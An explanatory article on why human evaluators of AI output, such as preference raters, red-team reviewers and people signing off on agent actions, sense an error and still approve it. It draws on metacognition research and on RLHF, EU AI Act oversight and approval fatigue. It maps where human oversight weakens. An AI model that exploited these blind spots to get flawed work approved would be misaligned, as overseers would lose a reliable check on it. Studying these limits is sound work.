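# Why human evaluators sense an AI error and still approve it

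## What does it mean to sense an error and approve it anyway?

People judge the output of AI systems at several points. They compare answers to give developers training data, try to provoke dangerous behaviour before a release, and approve or refuse actions that an AI proposes. An evaluator is anyone who does this judging, and a verdict is the judgment they record, such as "approve", "reject" or "A is better than B". Evaluators sometimes approve outputs that contain errors, in some cases after sensing that something was off. Psychologists study such feelings, and what people do about them, as part of metacognition, which is how people assess and steer their own thinking.

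In this invented example, Dana is a rater, an evaluator whom a company pays to label AI outputs. She sees two answers to a user who asked whether it is safe to leave a 1,500-watt space heater on overnight, and what eight hours would cost at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Answer A explains the fire risk in a tidy paragraph, recommends switching the heater off before going to sleep, and puts the cost at about 18 cents. Answer B makes the same safety points but is muddled and repetitive, and it puts the cost at $1.80. Under the project's guidelines, accuracy matters more than style.

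Answer B has the right figure. A 1.5-kilowatt heater uses 12 kilowatt-hours in eight hours, which costs $1.80 at 15 cents each, so answer A's figure of 18 cents is off by a decimal place. Dana doesn't do this calculation. She feels a slight doubt when she reads "18 cents" and rereads the sentence, but it's clearly written and she can't find anything wrong with it. She sees that B gives a different number, but B is so messy that she doesn't expect its arithmetic to be better. She has forty more comparisons to get through, so she picks A, and she has forgotten her doubt by the time the next question loads. If somebody had asked her just before the click how likely she was to be choosing correctly, she might have said 65%.

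### Monitoring and control

Most psychologists still describe what happened to Dana in terms from Nelson and Narens (1990), *Metamemory*, which splits thinking into two levels. Reading, remembering and comparing happen at the object level, while the meta level keeps a running model of how that work is going. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta level and produces an estimate of how likely one's answer is to be right. Control carries information back and uses the estimate to determine whether to answer, check further, change the answer or abstain. The two levels operate at the same time. In an example from Koriat (2007), *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, a student revising for an exam reads and memorises the material while tracking how well this is going and adjusting accordingly.

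Dana's hitch was monitoring. Her decision to reread the sentence was control, and so was her decision to stop rereading and click.

Nelson and Narens compare monitoring to listening on a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. They treat the two as logically independent, though in practice each usually affects the other. Because of this independence, an evaluator can sense quite accurately that a judgment is shaky, do nothing useful about it, and approve the error. Showing that evaluators feel doubt therefore doesn't show that the doubt improves their verdicts, and an evaluator who reaches a bad verdict may still have felt doubt.

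Monitoring ordinarily guides control. In *Meta-Reasoning*, Ackerman and Thompson (2017), who extended the framework from memory to reasoning and problem solving, liken monitoring to a thermostat, which tracks the temperature in the background and can switch the furnace on or off. Confident people act on their answer. Unsure people hesitate, look for more information or try another approach, and people who feel out of their depth ask for help or give up. Dana's doubt led only to a few seconds of rereading.

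"Doubt" covers several feelings that arise at different moments. A feeling of rightness is the sense, before any checking, that the first answer to come to mind is correct. Confidence is a person's stated probability that their judgment is correct, like the 65% Dana would have given if asked. A feeling of error is the experience that something has gone wrong. Ackerman and Thompson leave open whether it is a distinct signal or the bottom end of the same scale of certainty.

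On most accounts of metacognition, it is normal for Dana to feel uneasy about a number and have no idea why. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science separates monitoring that rests on feelings, such as how easily something came to mind, from monitoring that rests on reasons a person can state. A person can also feel that she knows a name she can't yet retrieve. In *How does metacognition work*, the philosopher Joëlle Proust argues that this feeling comes from features of the mental activity itself, such as how quickly it starts and how coherently it runs, rather than from a glimpse of the name.

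If that's right, Dana's hitch may have been a response to slight difficulty in processing "18 cents", which she could also have had with a correct figure. So saying that an evaluator "sensed an error" relies partly on hindsight, because the evaluator had a doubt that turned out to coincide with an error. The value of anyone's doubt depends on how often doubts and errors coincide, which is an empirical question.

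Unlike Dana, people sometimes trace the feeling to its source. Ackerman and Thompson describe an engineer designing a bridge who isn't as confident in her second design as she would like to be. After more thought, she realises she was bothered because the design, though good, will exceed the budget. She can then do something specific about it, and she calls a colleague about cheaper materials.

Dana's 65% describes her confidence in choosing A over B, and her confidence in the figure of 18 cents could be quite different. She might think the figure has only a 50% chance of being right and still be fairly sure that A is the better answer overall. A rater who reports doubt could be doubting a specific claim or the overall choice, and a developer would want to respond differently to each.

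### Four states behind one approval

The record of Dana's work contains the question, the two answers and her choice of A. At least four states of mind could have produced that record.

Suppose first that she feels no doubt. She reads "18 cents", finds it plausible because electricity is cheap, and moves on. The error is on the screen, but her monitoring gives her no sign of it, or even gives her a sense that all is well.

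In the case described above, she had an unlocated doubt. She felt that something was off but couldn't identify what, and she approved anyway.

Suppose instead that Dana has a discounted doubt. She notices that the cost looks low, considers how much that matters, and decides that the figure is probably close enough. She also decides that the user mainly wants to know about the fire risk, which A explains better. An evaluator's approval threshold is the confidence above which they approve an answer. If Dana's is 60% and she is 65% sure of A, then picking A meets her own standard. Whether that counts as a mistake depends on the task. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert (2025) stresses that the preferred answer in a comparison is often not correct, since it is only the better of the alternatives on offer and both may be wrong. Under Dana's guidelines,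 the wrong figure should have counted against A, though her choice might have been fine under looser ones.

Finally, Dana might do the sum, get $1.80, see that the guidelines favour B, and leave A selected. Psychologists call it acquiescence when someone recognises that a judgment is wrong and keeps it anyway. The term comes from research on superstition, where Risen (2016) used it in *Believing What We Do Not Believe* for intuitions that people hold on to. Risen and Nussbaum (2015) wrote in *Believing What You Don't Believe* that people can recognise that a superstitious belief is impossible and still persist in it. When Dana acquiesces, she believes that A is the wrong choice, whereas with a discounted doubt she believes that A is right all things considered.

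Unlocated doubt, discounted doubt and acquiescence all fit the description "sensed an error and approved it anyway", but approval without doubt doesn't, because the evaluator missed the error. How often such misses happen still matters. If they make up most approved errors, developers lose little by discarding evaluators' doubts, and evaluators asked on the form how sure they are would mostly report high confidence.

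Some of the states blur into one another. An evaluator who thinks "That's odd, but it's probably fine" can go from an unlocated doubt to a discounted one in about a second, and an approval threshold can operate without any conscious weighing. Ackerman and Thompson offer a similar list of reasons why people who could find the right answer to a problem don't. Their feeling of rightness may be strong, so they move on. It may be weak but still enough for the level of certainty they are aiming at. Or getting the answer right may not be their priority, because time is short or the effort seems too great. A strong feeling of rightness corresponds to approval without doubt, and a weak but sufficient one to discounted doubt. Lack of time or willingness cuts across the four states, since it could leave a vague doubt unexamined or a known error uncorrected. Their list also concerns people solving problems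 themselves, whereas Dana is judging an answer that a machine wrote, so the two lists may match less closely than they seem to.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different states. Laboratory work with misleading puzzles mostly addresses whether people who accept a wrong answer sense that anything is wrong, which distinguishes no doubt from unlocated doubt. Work on superstition and other stubborn intuitions addresses acquiescence. A study that counts how often people accept an AI's mistakes, without measuring their confidence, doesn't show which of the four states they were in.

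To separate the states, a researcher generally has to ask people what they felt or look for indirect signs such as hesitation. Nelson and Narens call subjective reports the main tool for studying monitoring, but they recommend treating them as a specialist in optics treats a telescope, as an instrument whose distortions can be studied.

### How human verdicts enter AI development

Dana's click produced a preference label, a record of which of two AI outputs a rater preferred. A statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reproduces a real one from a public dataset called PRISM. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it's worth checking a recent source. The label marks the second answer as preferred. That answer was also more careful, but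 the label would be the same if the user had chosen it for its length.

Developers collect such comparisons because nobody can write down an exact definition of a good answer. Lambert notes that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one from scratch. Developers then use the labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The basic version starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers use the preference labels to train a second model, the reward model, which rates how good a piece of text is with a single number. The language model then writes many answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

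Dana has no part in those later steps. The reward model stands in for her and the other raters, scoring answers that none of them read. One bad label among many thousands will hardly matter, but if raters share a tendency to prefer tidy answers with wrong figures, the reward model can come to score tidiness above accuracy. The language model will then drift towards tidy, wrong answers. Lambert warns that biases in preference data pass easily into the final model.

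RLHF is now only part of this stage of training. Developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the answer, and AI systems now supply much of the feedback that people used to give. Outsiders don't know the exact mix at the leading companies, but Lambert says those companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

Red-teaming calls for a different sort of verdict, because testers deliberately try to make an AI misbehave and somebody then judges whether it did. The practice began in military war games, where a "red team" played the enemy, and spread to cybersecurity and then AI, as Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. They interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use red-teaming datasets, and they argue that people construct harmfulness through their choices of prompts, categories and measures,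 rather than discovering it as a fixed property. Suppose a tester coaxes a chatbot into a vague reply about drug doses. A reviewer who marks the reply harmless has approved it, with or without a doubt. Such verdicts can matter well beyond the single conversation. The chipmaker NVIDIA, for example, treats human red-teaming as a critical part of its decisions to release a model.

The last route is sign-off, in which a person either must approve an AI's output before it takes effect or can overrule it. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output against other available evidence. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match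 before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, reports that the deadline for most high-risk systems is now 2 December 2027.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was built to ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how these requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company replaced most of the prompts with an automated check, as the default for new sessions on several of its plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users had been approving 97% of the permission prompts but rejecting 39% of the plans the agent proposed. Most of the commands were probably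 safe, so even careful users would have approved most of them. The 97% figure doesn't show how many users paused over a command, felt that something was off, and approved it anyway.

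## What makes an answer feel right before it has been checked?

People who approve something without pausing often do so because their first reaction already feels correct. Thompson (2010) argued in *Instinct vs Reason* that an intuitive judgment has two parts, its content (for Dana, "A is better") and the feeling of rightness that comes with it. On this account, a stronger feeling makes a person less likely to think again.

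To test this, a researcher has to record the feeling before the person checks anything, and then watch what they do next. A questionnaire at the end of the task comes too late.

### Answering every problem twice

In 2011, Valerie Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook had people answer each problem twice. Psychologists call this the two-response method, and *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness* (Wang and Thompson, 2019) traces it to a 2006 study by Shynkaruk and Thompson.

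One task in the 2011 paper was the base-rate problem. In an invented example, 995 accountants and 5 actors attend a conference, and one attendee, picked at random, is loud, funny and fond of attention. The task is to judge whether this person is more likely to be an accountant or an actor. The description suggests an actor. But accountants outnumber actors by 199 to 1, so the description would have to fit actors more than 199 times as often as accountants for "actor" to be the more likely answer.

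Participants first answer as fast as they can, with whatever comes to mind, and rate how right that answer feels. They then see the same problem again, with as much time as they want, and either keep their answer or change it. The researcher records how long the first answer took, the rating, how long the participant spent rethinking, and whether the answer changed.

In their review, Ackerman and Thompson describe the usual precautions against people checking their "first" answer before they give it. Researchers ask participants to confirm that they gave the first answer that came to mind, and often set a deadline or give them something else to keep in mind while they answer. The review also cites good evidence that giving a quick answer doesn't alter the nature of the final one.

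According to Wang and Thompson's account of the 2011 experiments, people took longer on base-rate problems when the description and the numbers suggested different answers. Their first answers to those problems felt less right, and they spent longer rethinking them and changed more of them. The researchers also split each person's first answers at that person's median response time, and found that people rated the faster half as feeling more right. Later studies found that on several other kinds of reasoning problem, people rethought less and changed fewer answers when their first answers felt more right.

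In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) give a good idea of how large these effects are. They gave 40 University of Waterloo students 48 syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and asked whether each conclusion followed. In one, the premises were that all weeds are oak trees and all oak trees are flowers, and the conclusion was that all flowers are weeds. This doesn't follow, because the premises only establish that all weeds are flowers. Students rated how right each first answer felt on a scale from 1 to 7.

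First answers that students kept had an average rating of 5.35, against 3.86 for those they changed. Students spent about 20 seconds rethinking the answers they changed and 11 seconds on the others. For the average student, the correlation between rating and rethinking time was −0.44, which is substantial for this sort of research. The correlation between speed and rating was much weaker, at −0.17, so speed could account for only about 3% of the variation in a student's ratings. The true link may be stronger, because speed is a noisy measure of how easily an answer came to mind. Still, coming to mind quickly seems to be only one of several things that make an answer feel right.

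The students also changed only about one answer in six, even with unlimited time. Ackerman and Thompson regard this as one of the most surprising findings from the method. They say that people often keep their first answer when they reconsider, so a correct final answer was usually correct from the start. Giving evaluators more time may therefore help less than one would hope.

As the session went on, the students in Stewart and colleagues' experiment became surer and rethought less. Between the first and second halves, the average rating rose from 4.98 to 5.24, rethinking time fell from about 14 seconds to 10, and the share of changed answers fell from 20% to 13%. The students may have been learning, since problems of the same type shared a logical structure. Boredom would also reduce rethinking time and the share of changed answers. Both learning and boredom could affect an evaluator with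 forty comparisons left.

All of these problems have a right answer, but evaluators often judge which of two replies is kinder or less harmful. *Metacognition in moral decisions* (2021) used the two-response method on moral dilemmas. In two studies, the feeling of rightness again predicted how long people spent rethinking and whether they changed their minds. So the feeling seems to regulate how much people rethink, even when there is no answer key.

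### Is it the ease or the feeling that matters?

A correlation between speed and rating doesn't show whether people judge an answer by how easily it came to mind or by how long the whole response took, including the click. To test this, Stewart and colleagues slowed the mouse pointer on half of the trials, which added about three seconds to the physical act of answering. The delay made no difference to the ratings, which averaged 5.12 with a normal pointer and 5.10 with a slow one. Students did change slightly more of their answers on slowed trials (19% against 15%), but the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion. Making evaluators wait before they can click "approve" would probably not make an approval feel less right, though it might help in some other way.

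Wang and Thompson tried to change how right an answer felt without changing how easily it came to mind. In their first experiment, 64 students judged 32 syllogisms. After each answer, students said whether their chance of solving the problem correctly, if they saw it again, was higher or lower than a percentage chosen at random from 10, 20, 80 and 90. They then rated how right their answer felt, from 0 to 100, and said whether they would like another try.

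Ratings averaged 83.8 after a high random number and 81.6 after a low one, but the number had no detectable effect on which problems students wanted to try again. Harder syllogisms, in which a person has to picture the premises in more than one way, took about two seconds longer. Answers to them also felt less right (80.5 against 84.9), and students asked to retry 23% of the harder problems, compared with 18% of the easier ones.

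Wang and Thompson suggest that the ease of answering creates an experience that drives the wish to reconsider, and that the rating is a report of this experience which other things can distort. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. A shift of two points on a 100-point scale is tiny and probably wouldn't affect behaviour much. The retries were hypothetical, because the students never saw a problem again. They also wanted to retry only about a fifth of the problems, which, as Wang and Thompson point out, left little room for a decrease. A second experiment had the same limitation, because the retry rate stayed at 20% even though the instructions warned that some problems were very difficult.

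The effect on the ratings is better supported, since it appeared in both experiments. When a developer asks raters how sure they are, the ratings will probably depend partly on irrelevant details of the form.

### Hard-to-read print

Fluency is the ease with which a person reads, understands or thinks of something. The research above concerns answer fluency, the ease with which an answer comes to mind. Perceptual fluency is the ease of making out the words, and for some years psychologists thought it mattered a great deal.

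The best-known evidence came from Alter, Oppenheimer, Epley and Eyre in 2007. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short maths problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the most famous, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The answer is 5 cents, but most people think of 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20. Forty Princeton students took the test, half in a normal font and half in one that was hard to read. The average score was 1.90 with the normal font and 2.45 with the hard-to-read one. Alter and colleagues proposed that the students with the hard-to-read font mistook the difficulty of reading for difficulty in the problems, and so thought harder.

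If this were right, a company could make its raters more careful by changing the font. The idea spread widely. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) counted more than 133 academic articles and at least three bestselling books that cited the experiment, including Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

*The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency as metacognitive cues* (Thompson, Prowse Turner and colleagues, 2013) tested both kinds of fluency and was the first serious challenge to the original claim. Answer fluency again predicted the feeling of rightness, which in turn predicted thinking time and changes of answer. Perceptual fluency had almost no effect. In five experiments, answers to hard-to-read problems felt as right as answers to clear ones, and people were equally confident and equally accurate. They spent longer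 on the hard-to-read problems, but this didn't lead them to change their answers. In two further experiments, however, hard-to-read print seemed to help people of high cognitive ability on the Cognitive Reflection Test, so the original claim may still hold for them.

Meyer and colleagues then pooled the Princeton experiment with every publishable attempt to repeat it that they knew of, for a total of 17 experiments and 7,367 people. Several of the people behind the 2013 paper, including Thompson, took part. People solved an average of 1.43 problems in a normal font and 1.42 in a hard-to-read one. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the hard-to-read font ran from 0.06 fewer problems solved to 0.05 more, so any real benefit would be too small to matter. Of the 17 experiments, only the original found a significant improvement.

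They also identified the probable source of the original result. The entire benefit came from one question, about machines making widgets, which 16 of the 20 students with the bad font solved, compared with only 4 of the 20 with the normal font. Half of a separate sample of 300 Princeton students got it right, so the students with the normal font had apparently been unusually weak on that question. If they had solved it at the usual Princeton rate, the difference between the two groups could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.36).

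Hard-to-read print didn't help people of high ability either, whether they were students at Yale or people who could solve all three problems once they had a hint. Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich (2020) later found the same in *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems*, whether or not people were good with numbers.

One small effect did hold up. In the four experiments that timed people, they took about 53 seconds to complete the test in a hard-to-read font and 50 in a normal one. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people may have spent the extra time reading or wondering about the font. So a tool that slows evaluators down doesn't necessarily make them more doubtful.

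Presentation may still influence evaluators. Dana read both answers in the same font, but Answer A was easier to follow because it was better organised, and experiments with fonts don't test that kind of ease.

### Statements that people have seen before

Repetition also makes text easier to process, and its effects have held up much better. People tend to judge a statement they have seen or heard before as truer than a new one, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that people take the ease of processing as a sign of truth.

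Fazio and colleagues found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015) that repetition made false statements seem truer, even to people who knew better. Repetition could therefore make the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth more believable to someone who knows that the Pacific is. Most researchers had assumed that knowledge would protect people, and that repetition would only make a false claim more persuasive when they didn't know the answer, as might happen with the claim that vitamin C prevents colds.

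They then compared two explanations for this. In the first, people search their memory and rely on ease only if they find nothing relevant. In the second, people rely on ease first and consult what they know only if that doesn't settle the matter. The second explanation fitted the data better, but this result is less well established than the basic effect, and *Rethinking Knowledge’s Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) has reopened the question.

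The result suggests how evaluators can miss an error they have the knowledge to catch. Dana may know what a kilowatt-hour costs and how to multiply, but that knowledge can't help her if a sense of ease leads her to judge the answer correct before she does the calculation. Raters who compare many outputs from one AI model may also see the same false claim repeatedly, and by the tenth time it could feel like common knowledge.

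Repetition can make a statement seem somewhat truer without making the reader fully believe it. Warren (2019), in *When false claims are repeated, we start to believe they are true*, also reports research in which people resisted this effect better when they behaved like fact-checkers and used what they already knew. Evaluators clearly instructed to check accuracy are in a somewhat similar position, at least while they are following the instructions.

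### When ease is a good guide

Judging by ease is often sensible. Ackerman and Thompson argue that a feeling of certainty is only as reliable as the cues behind it, so ease is a good guide when the things that bring an answer to mind easily also tend to make it right. An electrician who prices heaters every week would think of $1.80 at once, and would be right to trust the speed. They would probably find 18 cents jarring.

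Doubt can be informative for the same reason. Problems that bring two competing answers to mind, like the bat and the ball, take people longer and lead to more errors than problems that suggest a single answer. They also feel less right. In that comparison, people are less sure where they have more reason to be. (Whether a particular person who gives the wrong answer senses the clash is a question about conflict detection, and a harder one.)

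In other tasks, a feeling of ease can mislead people. The letters HIWEN and HNWEI both rearrange to make "whine". People judge anagrams like HIWEN to be easier, presumably because they can pronounce them, but these anagrams are harder to solve. Similarly, familiar subject matter in logic problems makes people more confident, but it can make them less accurate because they rely on what they already believe about the subject.

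Syllogisms show a third way this can happen. In one of Wang and Thompson's problems, all of the gardeners are psychologists and none of the fashion models are gardeners. It doesn't follow that some psychologists are fashion models, because every psychologist might be a gardener, in which case none of them could be a model. But it's easy to picture a psychologist who models and doesn't garden, and that picture fits both premises. People often stop at the first picture that fits, which feels complete, and accept the conclusion.

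Thompson and Morsanyi argued in 2012 that many intuitive answers feel strongly right because they come easily, even though ease is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. The people who most need to check their answers may therefore feel the least urge to do so.

### From one's own answers to text written by an AI

Most of this research is about answers people produce themselves, while evaluators read answers they didn't write. Applying the findings to AI output is therefore an inference, safer in some parts than in others.

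The students in the syllogism experiments read a conclusion that the researchers had supplied and decided whether to accept it, which is close to what an evaluator does. The researchers timed how quickly the verdict came to mind, so the closest equivalent for Dana is how quickly she thought "A is better". It seems reasonable to expect that a quick verdict will feel right to an evaluator and that she'll be less inclined to revisit it.

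There is less evidence that smooth prose makes people approve an answer quickly. Syllogisms are only three short lines, with too little style to test this. The best evidence on how ease affects judgments of someone else's answer is an experiment by Topolinski and Reber, which Ackerman and Thompson describe. People saw an anagram, an equation or a word puzzle, followed by a proposed solution, and judged whether the solution was correct. They accepted solutions that appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem more often than those that appeared after 150 or 300 milliseconds, whether the solutions were right or wrong. Timing alone can therefore make a supplied answer seem more correct. The experiment doesn't show whether a well-organised paragraph has the same effect.

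Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) studied errors buried in a text by using the two-response method with a trick question, which asks how many of each animal Moses brought aboard the Ark. People usually answer "two" because they miss that it was Noah. As with a wrong figure in an AI's answer, someone other than the reader made the mistake, and nothing draws attention to it. But the participants were asked to answer the question rather than approve it, and an evaluator who is looking for mistakes might do better.

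Evaluators also come up with their own answers. In *Using metacognitive cues to infer others' thinking*, Mata and Almeida (2014) told 81 people how somebody else had approached a problem like the bat-and-ball problem, for example that he had taken a long time over it, and asked them to guess his answer and then give their own. Participants who solved both of their tricky problems guessed in 77% of cases that a careful thinker would answer correctly. None of those who got both wrong guessed this. Most people who answered wrongly also reported having no other answer in mind. An evaluator who makes the same quick mistake as the AI may therefore have no other answer to compare with the AI's, and the ease of her own mistake could make the AI's answer feel right.

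Dana never worked out a cost of her own, so if ease misled her, it was the ease of reading. That cue has some value with human authors, because a person who doesn't understand electricity bills will often explain them badly. But a language model can state 18 cents or $1.80 equally clearly. Readers who learned to trust clear explanations from people may therefore trust them too much from a machine, though none of the experiments with fonts, syllogisms or repeated statements tested this directly.

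## Do people who accept a wrong answer feel that something is off?

A wrong answer that comes to mind easily tends to feel right, though perhaps not entirely. People who give the tempting answer to a trick problem often know the rule it breaks, and some may sense the clash. Psychologists call this conflict detection, and people often can't put what they sense into words.

Researchers disagree about how often people who give a tempting wrong answer feel that something is off. Some, including Daniel Kahneman, have argued that people monitor their intuitions too loosely to notice. Others think that people do notice but give the tempting answer anyway. Most evaluators who approve an error of this kind have a doubt to report if the second view is right, but not if the first is.

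### Signs of conflict that people don't mention

Much of the evidence comes from base-rate problems like the one about accountants and actors. In another, a psychologist has written descriptions of 995 women and 5 men and picks one description at random. It describes Jo, who is 23, is finishing an engineering degree, and likes to go out on Friday nights for beer and loud music. Most people say Jo is a man.

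In 2008, De Neys and Glumicic asked people to think aloud while they solved problems like this. Those who chose the answer that fit the stereotype hardly ever mentioned the numbers, even to dismiss them, which suggests they had ignored the numbers.

Physical measurements gave different results. In another 2008 study, De Neys, Vartanian and Goel scanned people's brains and found that the anterior cingulate cortex, which researchers believe helps detect conflict, was more active when the description and the numbers disagreed than when they agreed. This was equally true when people answered wrongly. De Neys, Moyens and Vansteenwegen (2010), in *Feeling we're biased*, found a similar pattern in skin conductance, which rises with arousal.

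None of this proves that people felt any doubt, because a brain region could register a clash without affecting what the person thinks of their answer. De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011) raised this objection to the earlier work in *Biased but in Doubt* and tested it by asking people how confident they were in their answers.

### The confidence experiments

In their first experiment, 247 psychology students in Leuven solved six base-rate problems in a booklet. Three were conflict problems like the one about Jo, and three were control problems, in which the description suggested the larger group. Each description appeared in a conflict problem for half the students and in a control problem for the other half, so the two kinds of problem differed only in which group was larger. After each problem, students turned the page and circled their confidence in their answer on a scale from 0% to 100%.

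Students solved 20% of the conflict problems and 95% of the control problems. Their confidence was about 10 points lower on the conflict problems, and the drop was the same size when the researchers counted only the conflict problems that students got wrong. So the numbers in the problems had some influence even on students who answered as if they hadn't read them.

The second experiment used the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Students read that Bill is intelligent, punctual and rather lifeless, and was good at maths in school. In the conflict version, they chose whether it was more likely that he plays in a rock band, or that he is an accountant and plays in a rock band. The second can't be more likely, because it is true only if the first is also true. Of 147 students, 24% got this version right, compared with 96%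 for a control version in which the single statement was that Bill is an accountant. Confidence was again about 10 points lower on the conflict version, including among students who got it wrong.

Students who see several of these problems in a row might start to notice that some of them have a catch. To rule this out, De Neys and colleagues also looked only at the first problem in each booklet, comparing the confidence of students who got a conflict problem wrong with that of students who started on a control problem. The difference was still clear for base-rate problems. For conjunction problems it was in the same direction but much weaker, and could more easily have been due to chance (p just under 0.095, where the usual cut-off is 0.05). The type of problem accounted for about 9% of the variation in confidence for base-rate problems and 2% for conjunction problems. A single confidence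 rating from one person is therefore weak evidence of whether they have met a conflict.

A third experiment tested 109 adolescents aged about 13 and 126 aged about 16 on both tasks, because the ability to monitor conflict is still developing at those ages. Confidence fell by 10 points in the older group and 4 in the younger. On the first base-rate problem, 16-year-olds who got a conflict version wrong were 67% confident on average, compared with 82% for those who started with a control version. For the 13-year-olds, the figures were 83% and 82%.

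De Neys and colleagues take this as evidence that younger adolescents don't yet sense that their answer is questionable. That seems too strong, since there were fewer than 30 people in each of those groups and the younger adolescents' confidence did fall somewhat overall. The researchers also acknowledge that younger people may know less about probability. Evaluators may also not know the relevant rule, in which case they can't sense that an answer breaks it.

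### What a ten-point drop can and can't show

An average drop of 10 points in confidence could mean that everyone became slightly less sure, or that one person in five lost 50 points and the others lost none. The statistics from the first experiment imply that the change varied a lot between students, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. If the changes followed a bell curve, about three in ten of the students who made errors were at least as confident in their wrong answer to a conflict problem as in their correct answer to a control problem.

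The drop also doesn't show that people knew what was bothering them. De Neys and colleagues suppose, from what people say when they think aloud, that they generally couldn't name the rule they were breaking. If so, their doubt was unlocated, like Dana's unease about "18 cents".

De Neys and colleagues discuss two views of what happened before the students answered. They favour the view that people notice the clash, try to suppress the tempting answer, and fail. In the other, the "weighing" view, people consider both answers, find the tempting one more convincing, and see no reason to suppress it. Both views predict lower confidence, but in the weighing view the students discount their doubt and give the answer they think is best.

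De Neys and Franssens found some evidence of suppression in 2009. After each problem, people saw strings of letters and had to decide whether each one was a word. They were slower to recognise words associated with the tempting answer if they had just solved a conflict problem, as though they had been suppressing that answer. The effect was weaker, but still present, among people who had given the tempting answer. This is some evidence against a pure weighing view, though it's rather indirect.

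Lower confidence may be a response to mixed evidence rather than to error. *The influence of conflict monitoring on meta-reasoning and response times* reports two experiments with base-rate problems in which people were slower and less confident on conflict problems whichever answer they gave. If so, their doubt didn't indicate which answer was wrong. In the Leuven experiment, by contrast, students who solved their first conflict problem correctly seemed about as confident as those who started with a control problem, but few students solved it. A developer who wants to use doubt to find bad verdicts needs to know which result is right, because doubt helps only if it is more common when the verdict is bad.

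### How many people, and on which tasks?

Frey and De Neys (2017), in *Is Conflict Detection in Reasoning Domain General?*, come closer to counting the people who feel doubt. They gave 318 students in Paris five kinds of reasoning problem, with two conflict and two control versions of each. Averaged over the tasks, 75% of the students were less confident when they got a conflict problem wrong than when they got a control problem right.

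The share of students whose confidence dropped is probably higher than the share who sensed a conflict. Confidence ratings are noisy, so even a student who noticed nothing would rate different problems slightly differently. Up to half of such students would report less confidence on the conflict problems by chance. So if a quarter of the students showed no drop, perhaps another quarter showed one by chance, and around half could have sensed a conflict. The true share could be somewhat higher, because noise would also hide the drop in some students who did sense one.

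Confidence fell by 23 points on bat-and-ball problems, by about 10 on most of the others, and by only 0.4 on syllogisms. One syllogism was "All mammals can walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales can walk." The conclusion follows from the premises, but people tend to reject it because they know it is false. Students who relied on their beliefs in this way showed no sign of doubt on average. This is worrying because judging whether an argument supports its conclusion is a large part of evaluating an AI's answer. However, some earlier research found signs of conflict on syllogisms, so the question is still open.

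Students who sensed conflict on one task weren't much more likely to sense it on another. The only clear link was between base-rate and conjunction problems, and it was weak (a correlation of 0.16). About 18% of the students showed a drop on every task where they made errors and 13% on none, though Frey and De Neys warn that this spread could be due to chance. With so few problems per task, a real but modest tendency to notice conflict would have been hard to find. Still, the results give a company little reason to expect that testing raters on one kind of problem would identify those who notice errors everywhere.

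In the base-rate problems above, one group is far larger than the other. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks*, tried less extreme ratios, such as 700 nurses and 300 writers. They told 63 students one trait of a person from the sample, such as being creative, and asked which group the person probably belonged to. The students followed the stereotype on about 90% of the conflict problems, where it pointed to the smaller group. When they did, their confidence averaged 78%, compared with 87% on control problems, and they took about 5 seconds to answer instead of 3.6.

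Yang and colleagues see this as evidence that people detect conflict even when the numbers are less striking. But it is weaker evidence about people who make errors, because the stereotype could easily be the better guide here. If writers are more than 7/3 times as likely as nurses to be creative, "writer" is the right answer even though there are fewer writers, and it would also be right to be a little less sure of it. Yang and colleagues avoid calling either answer correct.

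Conflict seems harder to notice when the reasoning is more complicated. *Conflict detection across various probabilistic reasoning tasks* (2026) compares base-rate problems with two other kinds of probability problem, the hardest of which requires people to combine several pieces of evidence. A smaller share of people detected a conflict as the tasks became more complex, and there was again little consistency across tasks.

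But people can also sense errors that involve no calculation. When Beucler and colleagues asked about the animals that Moses took on the Ark, people who missed the false name were less confident in their answer, even when they had little opportunity to deliberate. The size of the drop in confidence depended largely on how closely the false name was related to the true one.

### Doubt about the bat and the ball

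In Paris, the bat-and-ball problem produced the largest drop in confidence. It is also the problem on which researchers have most thoroughly documented people refusing to give up a wrong answer.

In *Feelings of error in reasoning*, Gangemi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Mancini gave 145 Italian students a stamp-and-envelope version of the bat-and-ball problem and an easy control problem. After each one, the students filled in a questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, about whether they'd had an unpleasant sensation of not doing the task as they should.

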